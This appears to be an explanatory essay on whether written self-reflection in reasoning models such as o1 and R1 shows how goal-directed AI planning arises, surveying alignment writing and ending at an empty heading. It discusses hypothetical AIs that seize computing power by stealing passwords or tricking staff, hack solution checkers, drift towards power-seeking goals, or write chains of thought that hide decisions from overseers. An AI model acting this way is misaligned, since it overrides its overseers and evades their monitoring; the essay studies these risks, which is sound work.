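# Self-Reflection in Reasoning Models as Evidence on How AI Consequentialism Arises

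## What reflection and consequentialism mean in a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Partway through a problem, the chains of thought of reasoning models also express doubt about a result, go back a few steps, or switch methods, which was rare in earlier models' working.

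Reflection here means any part of a chain of thought that assesses or revises an earlier part. It interests AI alignment researchers because it bears on an older dispute about how an AI system might come to choose actions by their predicted results. Some theorists expect systems to develop this skill by reflecting on their own strategies, while others expect training to instil it directly. Reasoning models produce a lot of written reflection to examine, but it is evidence for the first view only if it contributes to the skill. The model might have the same skill without it.

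### How a model writes and learns its chain of thought

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network takes in everything written so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling program draws one, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. Each part of the chain of thought therefore becomes input for what follows. Writing "that can't be right" makes a correction more likely in the next line, and writing down a subtotal means the network doesn't have to compute it again. Reflection could influence the final answer in this way. But the network also does a great deal of calculation within each step, in layers of numbers called activations, and these may encode the final answer many sentences before the text states it.

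Reasoning models learn to write this way mainly through outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the final result is right. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, was trained. A template requires the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of markers. The model writes sixteen separate attempts at each question. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against test cases. It awards points for correctness and for following the format, without grading the reasoning itself.

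The training compares the sixteen attempts by giving each an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that four of the sixteen are right, that a right answer scores one and a wrong one zero, and that all keep to the format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, within limits that keep each change small. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so in a right attempt, a check that corrected the answer is reinforced as much as one that did nothing.

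Trained this way, R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Unlike R1-Zero, R1 was trained on thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding thinking before its reinforcement learning, so some of its reflective phrasing may be imitation. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when the current one fails. OpenAI shows users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, so outsiders mostly study reflection in models with public weights, such as R1.

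### Self-verification, backtracking and strategy revision

Here is an invented chain of thought for a small counting problem.

> How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5? In the first ten there are five, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the total is 10 × 5 = 50. Let me check whether 5 belongs. It is divisible by 5, so 50 is wrong. Going back to the first ten, I get 1, 3, 7 and 9. But listing led to the mistake, so I'll count the numbers to exclude instead. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, and 10 numbers are multiples of both, so I exclude 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. That leaves 100 − 60 = 40.

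Self-verification is checking a step or answer already produced, as in the line that begins "Check". Backtracking is abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point, as in the return to the first ten numbers, where the method is still listing. Strategy revision is replacing the method in use with one of a different kind, as in the switch from listing to subtraction.

Published studies divide reflection into different categories, which affects what their figures mean. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) define backtracking as explicitly revising an approach after finding an error. This covers both the return to the first ten and the switch to subtraction. They also describe a small model that wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" early in training, but later just tried one solution after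 another without assessing them in words. Counting phrases like "let me check" would miss this later behavior.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines reflection more narrowly, as everything after the first candidate answer, which in the trace above means everything after "50". If the model had corrected the stray 5 one line sooner, before multiplying, the correction would have counted as ordinary forward reasoning. A program can apply this definition to thousands of traces, and the definition gives a clean measure of first-try accuracy, meaning how often the first candidate answer is right. But even if reflection in this sense achieves little, checks made before the first answer may still achieve a lot.

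### Consequentialism and the blender

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that an act's results decide whether it is right. AI theorists use the word for a way of choosing actions. The usual reference, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Consequentialist cognition* on Arbital, defines a system as consequentialist if it does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome it prefers. His usual example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Anyone who predicts that this AI will try to make itself smarter is assuming that it can forecast the results of improving itself and of staying as it is, that it expects improving itself to produce more paperclips, that it ranks futures by how many paperclips they contain, and that it acts on that ranking.

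One way to do this kind of reasoning is backward chaining. The reasoner starts from the desired end, asks what would bring it about, then asks what would bring that about, and continues until it reaches something it can do now. Gandhi and colleagues look for backward chaining in models that play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must combine given numbers to hit a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a player chaining backward might start from 32 = 8 × 4, see that the other three numbers have to make 8, and find that 30 − 25 + 3 does.

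Reasoning from ends to means already appears in models' reasoning traces on maths problems, but only within a tiny domain. By Arbital's definition, a chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist about chess and nothing else. People can plan across domains, for example by choosing moves to win a chess game, winning games to win a tournament, using the prize money to hire a car, and driving it to fetch milk. A system that could do this would be "a consequentialist about the real world", which is the kind that worries alignment researchers.

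A system can also have either reflection or consequentialism without the other. The chess program forecasts and chooses but never reviews how it plays. A model that checks a sum for errors is reflecting, though it need not be forecasting anything.

One outward sign of consequentialism is that a system reaches the same end from very different starting points, which would be an odd coincidence unless something were choosing the route. Yudkowsky illustrated this in a chatroom conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, which they later published. He had called GPT-2, an early language model, far less consequentialist than a human. Alexander found this hard to parse, since GPT-2 seemed to pursue the goal of imitating text very consistently. Yudkowsky compared the model to a blender, which may be very good at blending apples without having any goal of blending them. A different blender might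 spit out oranges, push itself off the counter, stick wires into a socket to burn open the produce door and grab some apples to blend. If it did this more than once, in different houses or from different starting conditions, Yudkowsky would say that it probably had some consequentialism in it.

By this test, high performance alone is weak evidence of consequentialism. A model may answer familiar types of maths questions very well without being a consequentialist. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is an intermediate case. Yudkowsky considers it more consequentialist than people usually are, because searching through possible moves is built into it, but only about Go. It would count as more of a consequentialist if, without being trained to, it started losing on purpose so that people would keep playing and it could win more games in total.

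The blender test doesn't rule out that a manufacturer trained the blender to burn open doors. In Gillen and mattmacdermott's *context dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue on the Alignment Forum, Gillen adds that to tell planning from the replay of trained behavior, an observer has to know enough about the system's history to be sure that the obstacles were new to it, and has to watch it overcome a variety of them.

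### The answer, the method and the goal

A model can reflect on its answer, as when it rejects 50 in the trace above, or on its method, as when it switches from listing to subtraction. It could also reflect on its goals or general policy, including why it takes on the tasks it does or whether its habits serve those goals. Maths traces show plenty of reflection on answers and some on methods, but the boldest theoretical claims are about reflection on goals.

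For example, in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect sufficiently capable AIs to examine their own goals, find conflicts among them and resolve those conflicts by their own standards. An AI with an impulse of curiosity might conclude that the impulse is a crude substitute for calculating what a piece of information is worth, and replace it with the calculation. Reflection would then have turned a trained habit into explicit consequentialist reasoning.

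*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) proposes a path from dropping a method to questioning a goal. It describes an agent's plans as a stack, with its broadest aims at the top and its current step at the bottom. To cope with long tasks, the agent has to be able to "step back", discarding the lower part of the stack and planning again from higher up. Ideally, it would do this whenever replanning from some level, with what it now knows, would change what it does next. Lucassen and colleagues speculate that an agent has to learn this skill in a very general form for it to be very useful. But nothing in a fully general version stops the agent from stepping back all the way to its broadest aims. If those aims would not survive its own scrutiny, the skill that makes it a better planner will eventually lead it to scrutinize them.

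Their test of stepping back covers only the lowest rung of that ladder, reconsidering how to solve a problem. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations chosen to resist factoring, told the models to start by factoring, and periodically interrupted to ask whether they should change approach. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it actually switched to the quadratic formula, and GPT-3.5-turbo did not. A separate test asked the two models to reconsider their preferences between cards in the game Dominion. The models sometimes preferred one card to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Asked whether to remove such a circle, GPT-4 always chose to, and GPT-3.5-turbo did not. Both models predate reasoning models, and preferences between cards are far from an agent's highest aims.

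*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) applies the same idea to a model's highest-level goals. The essay describes a future assistant that, while assembling product reviews, finishes a subtask, asks what it was for, and works its way up to the user's request. Usually it would then hand over the results. But it could keep going and ask why it follows users' requests at all, and might end up merging many trained habits into one overarching goal. The essay reports finding no experiments, as of September 2025, that directly studied this.

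Skill at lower levels may not carry over to goals. Arithmetic shows that 50 is wrong, but goals have no such outside test, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress. An AI that keeps mispredicting experiments has reason to fix its predictions whatever it wants, but an AI that wants to bake 300-metre cheesecakes will find, on reflection, that wanting them is a good way to get them. Frequent self-correction in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do if it examined its goals. A model's general habits fall somewhere between its calculations and its goals. Gillen imagines an agent whose training gave it one particular research style. After six months of reading other people's work, it might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas and start correcting this. His partner in the dialogue thinks such trained-in leanings could keep shaping which strategies a competent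 agent considers.

### Causal, performative or redundant

Reflection in a chain of thought can be causal, performative or redundant. It is causal if it changes the model's answer and the model would do worse without it. It is performative if it reads like reconsideration but has no effect on the answer. It is redundant if it could affect the answer but doesn't improve on what the model would achieve without it. Suppose a model writes the counting trace above. If deleting the check would leave it with 50, the check was causal. If its activations had already fixed the answer at 40 while the text was still questioning the number 5, the questioning was performative. If the text had reached 40 on the first attempt and a sound second count also gave 40, the second count was redundant, because it could have caught a mistake but there wasn't one.

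*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a measurable definition of performative reasoning. A chain of thought is performative when the model is already confident of its answer internally but keeps writing as though it were undecided. The paper found this often on easy questions that mostly need recall, and much less on hard science questions. Backtracking and sudden realisations, however, appeared almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence shifted a lot. This counts against dismissing all reflection as performative, though it does not show that the written words caused the shifts.

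The leading evidence that reflection is redundant comes from Kang and colleagues, who found that over 90% of the reflections they examined did not change the candidate answer. They also found that training a model on texts with more reflection mainly improved its first answers. Reflection can evidently be useful as training material even if it is superfluous when the trained model writes it.

The three possibilities lead to different predictions about unfamiliar situations, where forecasting an AI's behaviour matters most. If reflection is causal, the model has a procedure it can apply to problems its training never covered, and it may get past new obstacles as the second blender did. Gillen argues that if o1's chain of thought does produce robust planning, then a further algorithm is running on top of the language model, and how the underlying network generalises is a poor guide to how that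 algorithm will. It would be better to predict the algorithm's behaviour by asking which actions lead to the goal.

If reflection is redundant, the skill is in the weights, and it is safer to predict that it will hold up in situations that resemble training and may fail elsewhere. Arbital calls an extreme case of this "pseudoconsequentialism". A program that has learned to play Pong may just repeat whatever won before, which looks like planning as long as the game stays the same. Natural selection shaped human bodies and drives as if it were aiming for offspring, but it did not respond when people invented birth control. However, stored skills might combine into behaviour that copes with a great deal of novelty, which is roughly what mattmacdermott expects of more capable models. A check that is redundant on familiar problems may also start to matter on strange ones, and tests on familiar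 problems cannot rule that out.

If reflection is performative, the text is a bad guide to what the model will do. A chain of thought might discuss the risks of an action that was already determined in the activations at the start, so a person reading it for warning signs would learn little. There could still be consequentialism in the model. A chess program evaluates the results of its moves without writing anything, and a language model's activations might do something similar. The evidence for it would have to come from somewhere other than the text.

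## Reflection and the other routes to consequentialist behaviour

An AI system could come to choose actions by their predicted results in at least four ways. Engineers can program it to make the predictions, training can store the skill in a network's weights, or the system can imitate people who plan. The fourth way is reflection, in which the system notices that its habits are not achieving its goal and replaces them. A reasoning model may well combine several of these, so theorists disagree mainly about which one produces the behaviour when a problem is new.

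### Search, training, imitation and reflection

AlphaGo is the standard example of built-in search. Its programmers wrote a procedure that tries out moves, replies and further moves on an internal copy of the board. One neural network proposes moves worth trying, and another estimates the chance of winning from the positions the search reaches. Training improved the networks but didn't change the search procedure, which runs on every move, however unfamiliar the position. Language models have no such procedure. If they search at all, they have learned to do it, either in their activations or in the text they write.

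Directly trained competence works without reflection when the model uses it. Outcome reward strengthens whatever computation led to success, and after enough problems the weights hold the results of much trial and error. Machine-learning researchers call this amortising, because training does the computation once and the model doesn't have to repeat it. What the weights store could be quite shallow, such as the usual method for a type of equation. It could also be a general planning procedure that runs in the activations without appearing in the text.

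Imitation starts earlier, when a language model learns to predict human writing. Much of that writing records people pursuing goals, so a model that predicts it well has to continue their plans sensibly. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that most of a language model's ability comes from this imitation. He describes the later training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like, as a "gentle thumb on the scale" that selects the more helpful of the model's existing behaviours. His description fits training on human feedback better than the outcome reward that produced R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics. Models could also learn the phrases they use when reflecting through imitation, as R1 may have done.

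The reflection route requires more of a system. The system needs some representation of its goal, evidence that its current method isn't achieving that goal, and the ability to come up with an alternative. The change of method also has to last. In a reasoning model, it normally lasts only while the text recording it remains in the model's input, unless later training copies it into the weights. Some of the theories below require changes that last much longer than one chain of thought.

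### The researcher who needs more computing power

Gillen and mattmacdermott contrast the reflection view with the trained-competence view in some detail in a dialogue they published unfinished. They began by disagreeing about goals. mattmacdermott thought that a highly capable AI must be able to work towards goals, but that which goal it pursued, if any, might depend on the context. Gillen replied that such context-dependent goals are unstable because the AI would change them on reflection.

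Gillen and mattmacdermott consider an AI that carries out a six-month machine-learning project and finds partway through that it needs more computing power. It might look for sources, discover some graphics processors (GPUs) on a server, and try one way of getting into the server after another. It could search files for passwords, ask staff for access, trick them into granting it, or exploit a program that it has permission to run. If everything failed, it would look for other sources or for a way to use less computing power. The two disagree about whether an AI that can do the research would also pursue computing power this way.

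mattmacdermott thinks it might not. An AI that learned from human data would pick up the tactics people use and a knack for combining them. If seizing GPUs is not among those tactics, the AI "just wouldn't think to do it". Gillen at first took this to mean a planner with a list of forbidden strategies. But mattmacdermott had in mind something with no general planner in it, only a collection of mental habits that add up to goal-directed behaviour within a certain domain.

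Gillen described this as a position on a spectrum. At one end, a program repeats a memorised sequence of actions. At the other end, a program works out every action on the spot by reasoning backward from a target outcome. Programs in between store patterns, and the more abstract the patterns, the less a new situation has to resemble training for the program to handle it. mattmacdermott accepted the spectrum but doubted that a whole system occupies one point on it. The same system might choose chess moves by looking ahead and jokes by repeating ones from its training. It might also contain knowledge of how to break into a server but never use it in planning.

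Gillen answers that research constantly requires noticing that some knowledge is missing, getting it, and planning again with it. An AI that makes real discoveries must have learned this habit in thousands of variants, so he expects it to work almost everywhere, including on what the AI already knows about servers. He also claims that any novel six-month project would contain more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than the search for GPUs does. This claim is his main crux, though he admits that "different" has no good definition here.

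mattmacdermott had no refutation, but later offered a case in which knowledge stays out of reach. Some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, can't name her son. Such a model would find it easier to convince Tom Cruise that it knows his mother than to convince her that it knows her son. Gillen agreed that a model may retrieve some facts more easily than others, but thought that the procedures for trying are general. A person who can't recall something may think of a hundred related things, or consider where the answer might be written down, and these methods work for most kinds of fact.

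### Another algorithm, or better habits?

Gillen said that language models mostly lacked robust planning, meaning planning that still works when entirely new obstacles appear. He had in mind models that were given an easy version of a well-known riddle and gave the answer to the original. A possible exception was o1, whose chain of thought he suggested might be a further algorithm on top of the language model. The network and its text together could carry out a loop of trying, assessing and revising that the network can't complete in a single pass.

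mattmacdermott replied that what language models lack is a kind of behaviour, and that it's less clear whether they lack an algorithm. Consider two chess programs that both search a tree of moves. One rates positions with excellent learned estimates, and the other uses a few hand-written rules. The program with learned estimates plays far better and looks more purposeful, yet it is no more consequentialist on the inside. Language models might improve in the same way, by running the same sorts of habits more competently, including the habits visible in a chain of thought. On this view a more capable system relies more on what it has memorised, because it has amortised more useful kinds of computation.

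Gillen didn't regard this as a real alternative, because he counts any algorithm that stays on course despite new obstacles as consequentialist, whatever its parts. That definition classifies the system but doesn't answer mattmacdermott's question about how far its skill extends. Gillen's point about stored plans is stronger. He agrees that they are very useful, but argues that they help least when an obstacle is new, which is also when it is hardest to tell which plans are out of date.

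The last example is an agent with a trained-in research style. In mattmacdermott's version, developers reward the agent for competence and for ideas that GPT-4 grades as similar to those of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. mattmacdermott expects this to leave the agent's goal unchanged, so the result would be a fairly competent consequentialist that keeps overlooking some good approaches.

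Gillen thinks nobody can know where in the network the training would put a leaning towards a Schmidhuber-like style. If the leaning ended up as a habit, the AI could notice how its work differed from other people's and correct it, for instance by asking them how they get their ideas and practising imitating them. If the leaning ended up as something the AI wants, the AI would plausibly keep the style even after finding that it made the AI worse at pursuing another goal.

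This small-scale example of the reflection route shows two limits. Reflection removes only the habits that get in the way of something the AI already wants. The AI also needs evidence of the fault, which here comes from other people's papers. mattmacdermott could add that comparing one's own ideas with other people's is itself a habit, which the AI must have got from somewhere.

### The argument from novel obstacles

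Gillen had earlier made the case for planning at greater length with Peter Barnett in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024). They consider AIs that can do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody can list the steps to a cure in advance, so people can specify the task only by its outcome. The obstacles are unpredictable and varied. A project might need a new data structure, a different steel supplier, or a fix for a strange hardware fault.

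An AI can't have memorised a response to every such obstacle, because there is no end to them. It must therefore work out responses as obstacles arise, which requires some way to recognise which actions lead to success. Gillen and Barnett add that working out a response takes computation, whether in training or afterwards, and that preparing for every possible obstacle would take far more of it than dealing only with those that turn up. They also argue by induction that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind.

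They give a formal definition of a consequentialist goal:

MI(a ; g | s) ≤ ε

Here a stands for the AI's early actions, s for a short run of later states of the world, and g for whether the AI achieved the goal. MI is mutual information, a measure of how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The bar means "given that we know s", and ε is a small number. The formula means that once we know those later states, learning what the AI did tells us almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. If the goal is that a patient has no cancer cells in June, a perfect scan in June shows whether it was achieved, and the treatment matters only through its effect on the scan result.

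For a constraint on conduct, by contrast, c stands for whether the AI kept to the constraint. It depends mainly on the early actions and states, and later states add almost nothing. For example, a transcript of a conversation shows whether the AI lied in it, whatever happens next year. Many tasks combine constraints with an outcome goal. In chess, the rules limit the moves, and the goal is checkmate.

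The formula only classifies goals. A program that replayed memorised moves could still be working towards an outcome in this sense, so the link to planning depends on the argument from obstacles. Gillen and Barnett claim only that planning is a good approximate description of how such an AI behaves. Their example of an imperfect case is a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but can't get up after a fall. They accept that a capable AI may have constraints as well as outcomes to pursue.

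If the argument succeeds, it rules out an AI that does novel science from stored answers alone. But it allows for AlphaGo-style search, or for a planner that training had stored in the weights. The case for reflection depends on a further claim, that hard research requires an AI to direct its own learning. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, a way of doing difficult integrals numerically, because their existing skills weren't enough. If people had to spot every such gap for an AI, it would work little faster than they do. So the AI has to notice for itself what it can't yet do, which is reflection on its own abilities.

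Gillen and Barnett think this kind of self-improvement could also change an AI's goals. Suppose developers penalise an AI for hacking the program that checks its puzzle solutions, hoping to give it something like a moral constraint. The penalty might instead give the AI a false belief that happens to produce the same behaviour during training, and the AI may correct that belief as it learns more.

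### A goal in every task and one goal for every task

A sceptical essay, *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, accepts much of this. It compares future AIs to a laboratory rat that has learned to walk three steps and push a lever when a note sounds. Put the rat six steps away and it will probably walk six steps, so it is more useful to describe the rat as heading for the lever than as repeating a movement. The essay expects AIs to be flexible in this sense and to overcome obstacles. It objects to what people infer from that, and the objection is about the order of two phrases:

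- For every training episode, there is some outcome that the AI pursues in it.
- There is some outcome that the AI pursues in every training episode.

The claim about "every episode" at the top of the list doesn't imply the claim about a single outcome below it, because an AI could pursue a different outcome in each episode. In one episode, an assistant might make sure that its user gets to a meeting next Thursday, and in another it might investigate a scientific question. Each time it plans for a result in the world, but the prompt determines which result. According to *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, Gillen and Barnett show at best that an AI pursues some outcome in each episode, while the best-known stories of AI takeover require it to pursue the same outcome in all of them. Training on a broad range of tasks may even work against a single overriding preference, because such a preference would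 have many chances to interfere with the tasks.

According to the essay, a goal that an AI adopts in one context need not become permanent, even if any long-term goal gives the AI some reason to protect it from change. Having some reason to do something doesn't make it the best thing to do. Someone who likes money has some reason to rob a poorly guarded bank, but wouldn't do it unless it were best in light of everything they value. Likewise, an assistant that takes on tasks because it is disposed to help people could let go of each task's goal when the task ended.

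The objection does not count against the idea that reasoning models plan within a task. To choose actions for their predicted results, a model needs only a preferred outcome at the time, so it can revise its approach to a maths problem without having any goal beyond that problem. A single goal across all tasks would require something to unite the AI's many goals, and several theorists think reflection could do this.

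### How reflection might unite an AI's goals

Byrnes examines what he calls the Internal Competition Argument, the idea that consequentialist preferences win out over other preferences when an AI reflects. He uses "consequentialist" more narrowly than Arbital does, for preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, and especially long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. The argument could apply to an AI that wants to cure a disease and also dislikes deceiving people. Wanting a cure gives it a reason to get rid of the dislike, which sometimes stands in the way, but the dislike gives it no similar reason to stop wanting a cure.

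Byrnes thinks the argument is probably wrong or at least overstated. In his view, an AI will optimise something only if it wants to, and only by methods it wants to use, but he has seen people treat "optimization pressure" as a force that acts on the AI from outside. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend has a non-consequentialist preference and may put all their intelligence into it. Byrnes has seen people picture such preferences instead as rules that an AI obeys grudgingly while it looks for loopholes.

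The argument looks stronger when an AI builds a successor or rewrites itself. An AI that refuses to kill need not care whether its successor also refuses, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive has reason to build a successor that wants the same. But this is a difference between preferences about the AI's own conduct and preferences about the world, which need not be about the distant future. An AI might want people to keep control of their lives continuously. That preference would pass to a successor as easily as a wish about the distant future, and it would rule out seizing control now in order to hand it back later.

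Byrnes also discusses a Training Argument, which involves no reflection. According to this argument, training selects for high reward, and in the limit the highest-scoring systems would be those that purely pursue reward. He finds this "real and scary" for future AIs that learn as brains do, because of the reward functions developers normally use. If the argument is right, training alone could produce the kind of AI that reflection would produce according to the Internal Competition Argument.

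Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a gentler process, in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they recognized Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Utilitarians do it with morality when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. The agent has to balance simplicity against conservatism, which means preserving the values it already has.

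An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematise these into the goal of gaining power over the world. Another AI might systematise obedience and human morality into the goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. Ngo also describes the reverse process, in which an AI that values resources in general may come to value only money after training where money is the only resource.

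The evidence for this is mostly analogy with people, who systematise their morals but rarely their tastes in food. Ngo thinks that AIs may systematise much less than people do. Even when they do, it needn't lead towards consequentialist preferences. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the example of an AI that makes corrigibility, its willingness to accept correction, the foundation of its other values. Corrigibility is hard to express as a preference about outcomes.

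Ngo allows for two ways a model's values could become simpler and more unified. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, might simplify the values without any reasoning by the model. Or the model might work out which new values would best unify its old ones, intending training to store the conclusion. So a researcher who found a single broad goal in a model would still need to determine whether reflection had produced it.

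Seth Herd has argued that capable language-model agents will reason about their goals by default. In his example, an assistant's reasoning moves from product reviews up to its reasons for following requests. Developers train agents to question their subgoals and to clarify what users mean, because misunderstandings ruin long tasks. Herd sees no sharp line that would keep this questioning from reaching an agent's top-level goals. The agent would also have something to learn by questioning them, because they exist only as tendencies spread through its weights, and neither the agent nor its developers can state them exactly.

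Reinforcement learning on long tasks punishes an agent for changing its goal midway. But the punishment stops once the agent no longer does this in training, so its resistance to goal changes may be only just strong enough for the situations that came up there. Reasoning can take the agent beyond those situations even if its surroundings stay the same, for example when it asks how one of its values would apply if it ran the world.

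An obvious objection is that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. People can ask why they get thirsty, and may even wish they didn't, but they still get thirsty. Training may have made models follow instructions just as persistently. Hunger strikers are a possible counterexample, since they adopt a goal by reasoning and put it ahead of a basic drive, though many of them keep drinking. Herd tried out the idea in one long conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The model could produce many of the relevant arguments itself, but it needed a lot of prodding to explore them in depth. The conversation shows that the model can follow such reasoning with a helpful questioner, but gives little evidence of whether it would start reasoning this way on its own.

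### Two questions about the same habit

Training could produce the habit of reflecting, and reflection could still cause success within an episode. Suppose that checking turns some of a model's failing attempts into successes during training. Outcome reward then makes checking more common, and the trained habit later helps the model solve new problems. Gillen's account of research is similar. He expects training to produce the pattern of noticing and filling gaps in knowledge, and he expects that pattern to help the AI overcome obstacles. So evidence that training instils reflection doesn't favour directly trained competence, unless the reflection also turns out not to contribute to success.

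Whether reflection helps a model is a separate question from whether outcome reward produced it. Training could make a model check its work constantly without any benefit, because the reward goes to every token in a successful attempt, including checks that didn't help. Reflection could also help when outcome reward did nothing to produce it, for example if the model learned the habit from human text or a user asked it to look for mistakes.

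Reflection that is useful early in training might also become unnecessary later. If a model tries one method, rejects it and succeeds with another, the reward strengthens the successful method as well as the rejection, so the model may eventually begin with the better method. Someone who tested only the finished model would find its reflection redundant, even though the model might never have found the method without it. Ngo suggests something similar for values, where training distills a model's thoughts about difficult trade-offs into its weights. Finding out how a skill arose therefore takes experiments on training, because experiments on finished models can only show how the skill works now.

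### Four predictions

If reflection is what makes reasoning models succeed, removing it should hurt most on problems unlike those in training. A stored method usually works on a familiar problem, but on an unfamiliar one the model has to find out that the method fails before it can look for another. If success comes from directly trained skills instead, removing reflection should hurt only a little on both kinds of problem. The model would solve unfamiliar problems when its stored skills happened to cover them, and writing out more doubts would rarely help when they didn't. A fair test has to match the problems for difficulty, since unfamiliar ones are often harder. It also has to account for the computation lost when the reflective text is deleted.

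If the behaviour arises through reflection, the model's internal answer should also change around the points where it reconsiders in the text, at least when there was a mistake to correct. Researchers can check this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's answer from its activations partway through the chain of thought. If the competence was trained directly, the answer should often be settled early, and later doubts in the text should not change it. A shift would still be weaker evidence than a successful removal test, because the network might revise its answer without relying on the written reflection, which might merely record the revision.

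The habit should transfer to domains where training never rewarded it. Gillen expects this of any pattern that a model has learned across thousands of different contexts, and Lucassen and colleagues speculate the same about any useful skill of stepping back from a plan. A possible human precedent comes from a comment on Ngo's essay, *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, which suggests that people learned from scientific thinking to systematise things in general and then began to systematise their values too. If the checks are instead a directly trained competence, they should be useful in areas like those that training covered, and fewer or worse elsewhere. Evidence of transfer therefore requires checks that catch mistakes in domains where training didn't reward them. Counting phrases isn't enough, because a model can imitate human doubt in any domain.

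Finally, the revisions should serve a stable goal. A model that drops one method for another should still be trying to solve the same problem, and it should switch when doing so would help. Lucassen and colleagues argue that an agent should step back only when a fresh plan would change its next action, because stepping back sooner wastes time working out the same plan again, and stepping back later means it has wasted time on a plan it was going to abandon. If the behaviour comes from directly trained competence, the model should instead switch when a situation resembles those in which switching helped during training, for instance after a certain number of failed attempts, whether or not switching makes sense this time.

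Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, suggests another way to test this prediction. He wants to distinguish AIs that are committed to a norm from those that merely conform to it. His criterion is whether a system whose internal limits change switches to the way of thinking that best serves the same aim within the new limits. For example, an experimenter could cut the amount of text a model may write and see whether it moves to the method that works best within the smaller allowance. A model that had only learned to imitate good working would be more likely to carry on as before and run out of room. But a planner that training had stored in the activations could also pass this test without writing any reflection. Passing would be good evidence of consequentialism within the task, but it would favour the reflection route only if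 the model failed without its reflection.

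## When self-checking can raise accuracy, and why training may keep checks that do nothing

Simple probability shows that a model doesn't have to be very good at checking for its checks to raise its accuracy, so reflection could plausibly contribute to the success of reasoning models. But the usual training method scores each attempt as a whole, so a model could also end up with checks that contribute nothing.

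### The two error rates

Suppose that a model proposes an answer, checks it, and either accepts it or starts again from scratch, until it accepts one. Let p be its first-try accuracy, a the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and b the chance that it rejects a right one. In each round it accepts a right answer with probability p(1 − b) and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)a. Otherwise it is back where it began. Its final accuracy is therefore the share of right answers among those it accepts:

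accuracy = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

With p = 0.6 and b = 0.1, a model that accepts half of its wrong answers (a = 0.5) has an accuracy of 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.20), or about 0.73. If it accepts nine in ten of them, its accuracy is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6, the same as without checking. In general, accuracy exceeds p exactly when a + b is below 1, that is, when the model accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A checker that flips a coin has a + b = 1, so accuracy stays at p.

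The two kinds of error affect accuracy and the number of attempts differently. With the rates swapped (a = 0.1 and b = 0.5), accuracy rises to 0.88, but the model needs 2.9 attempts on average instead of 1.35. A model that can write only a limited amount may do better with a lenient checker, or by using the same computation for several attempts in parallel.

A useful check can also leave most answers unchanged. If p = 0.95, a = 0.5 and b = 0.02, the model confirms its first answer more than 95% of the time, yet checking cuts its error rate from 5% to 2.6%. Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections leave the candidate answer unchanged, but this does not by itself show that the reflections are worthless.

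The formula's weak point is its assumption that retries are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that p is 0.6 because the model always solves 60% of the problems and always fails the other 40% in the same way. Then a retry only repeats the error, and accuracy stays at 0.6 however good the checker is. Real models presumably fall between these extremes. The check may repeat the error too, since a model that has misread a question will probably misread it again when it checks. Strategy revision might help, because a different method is less likely to reproduce the same mistake.

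### A theorem and some very small models

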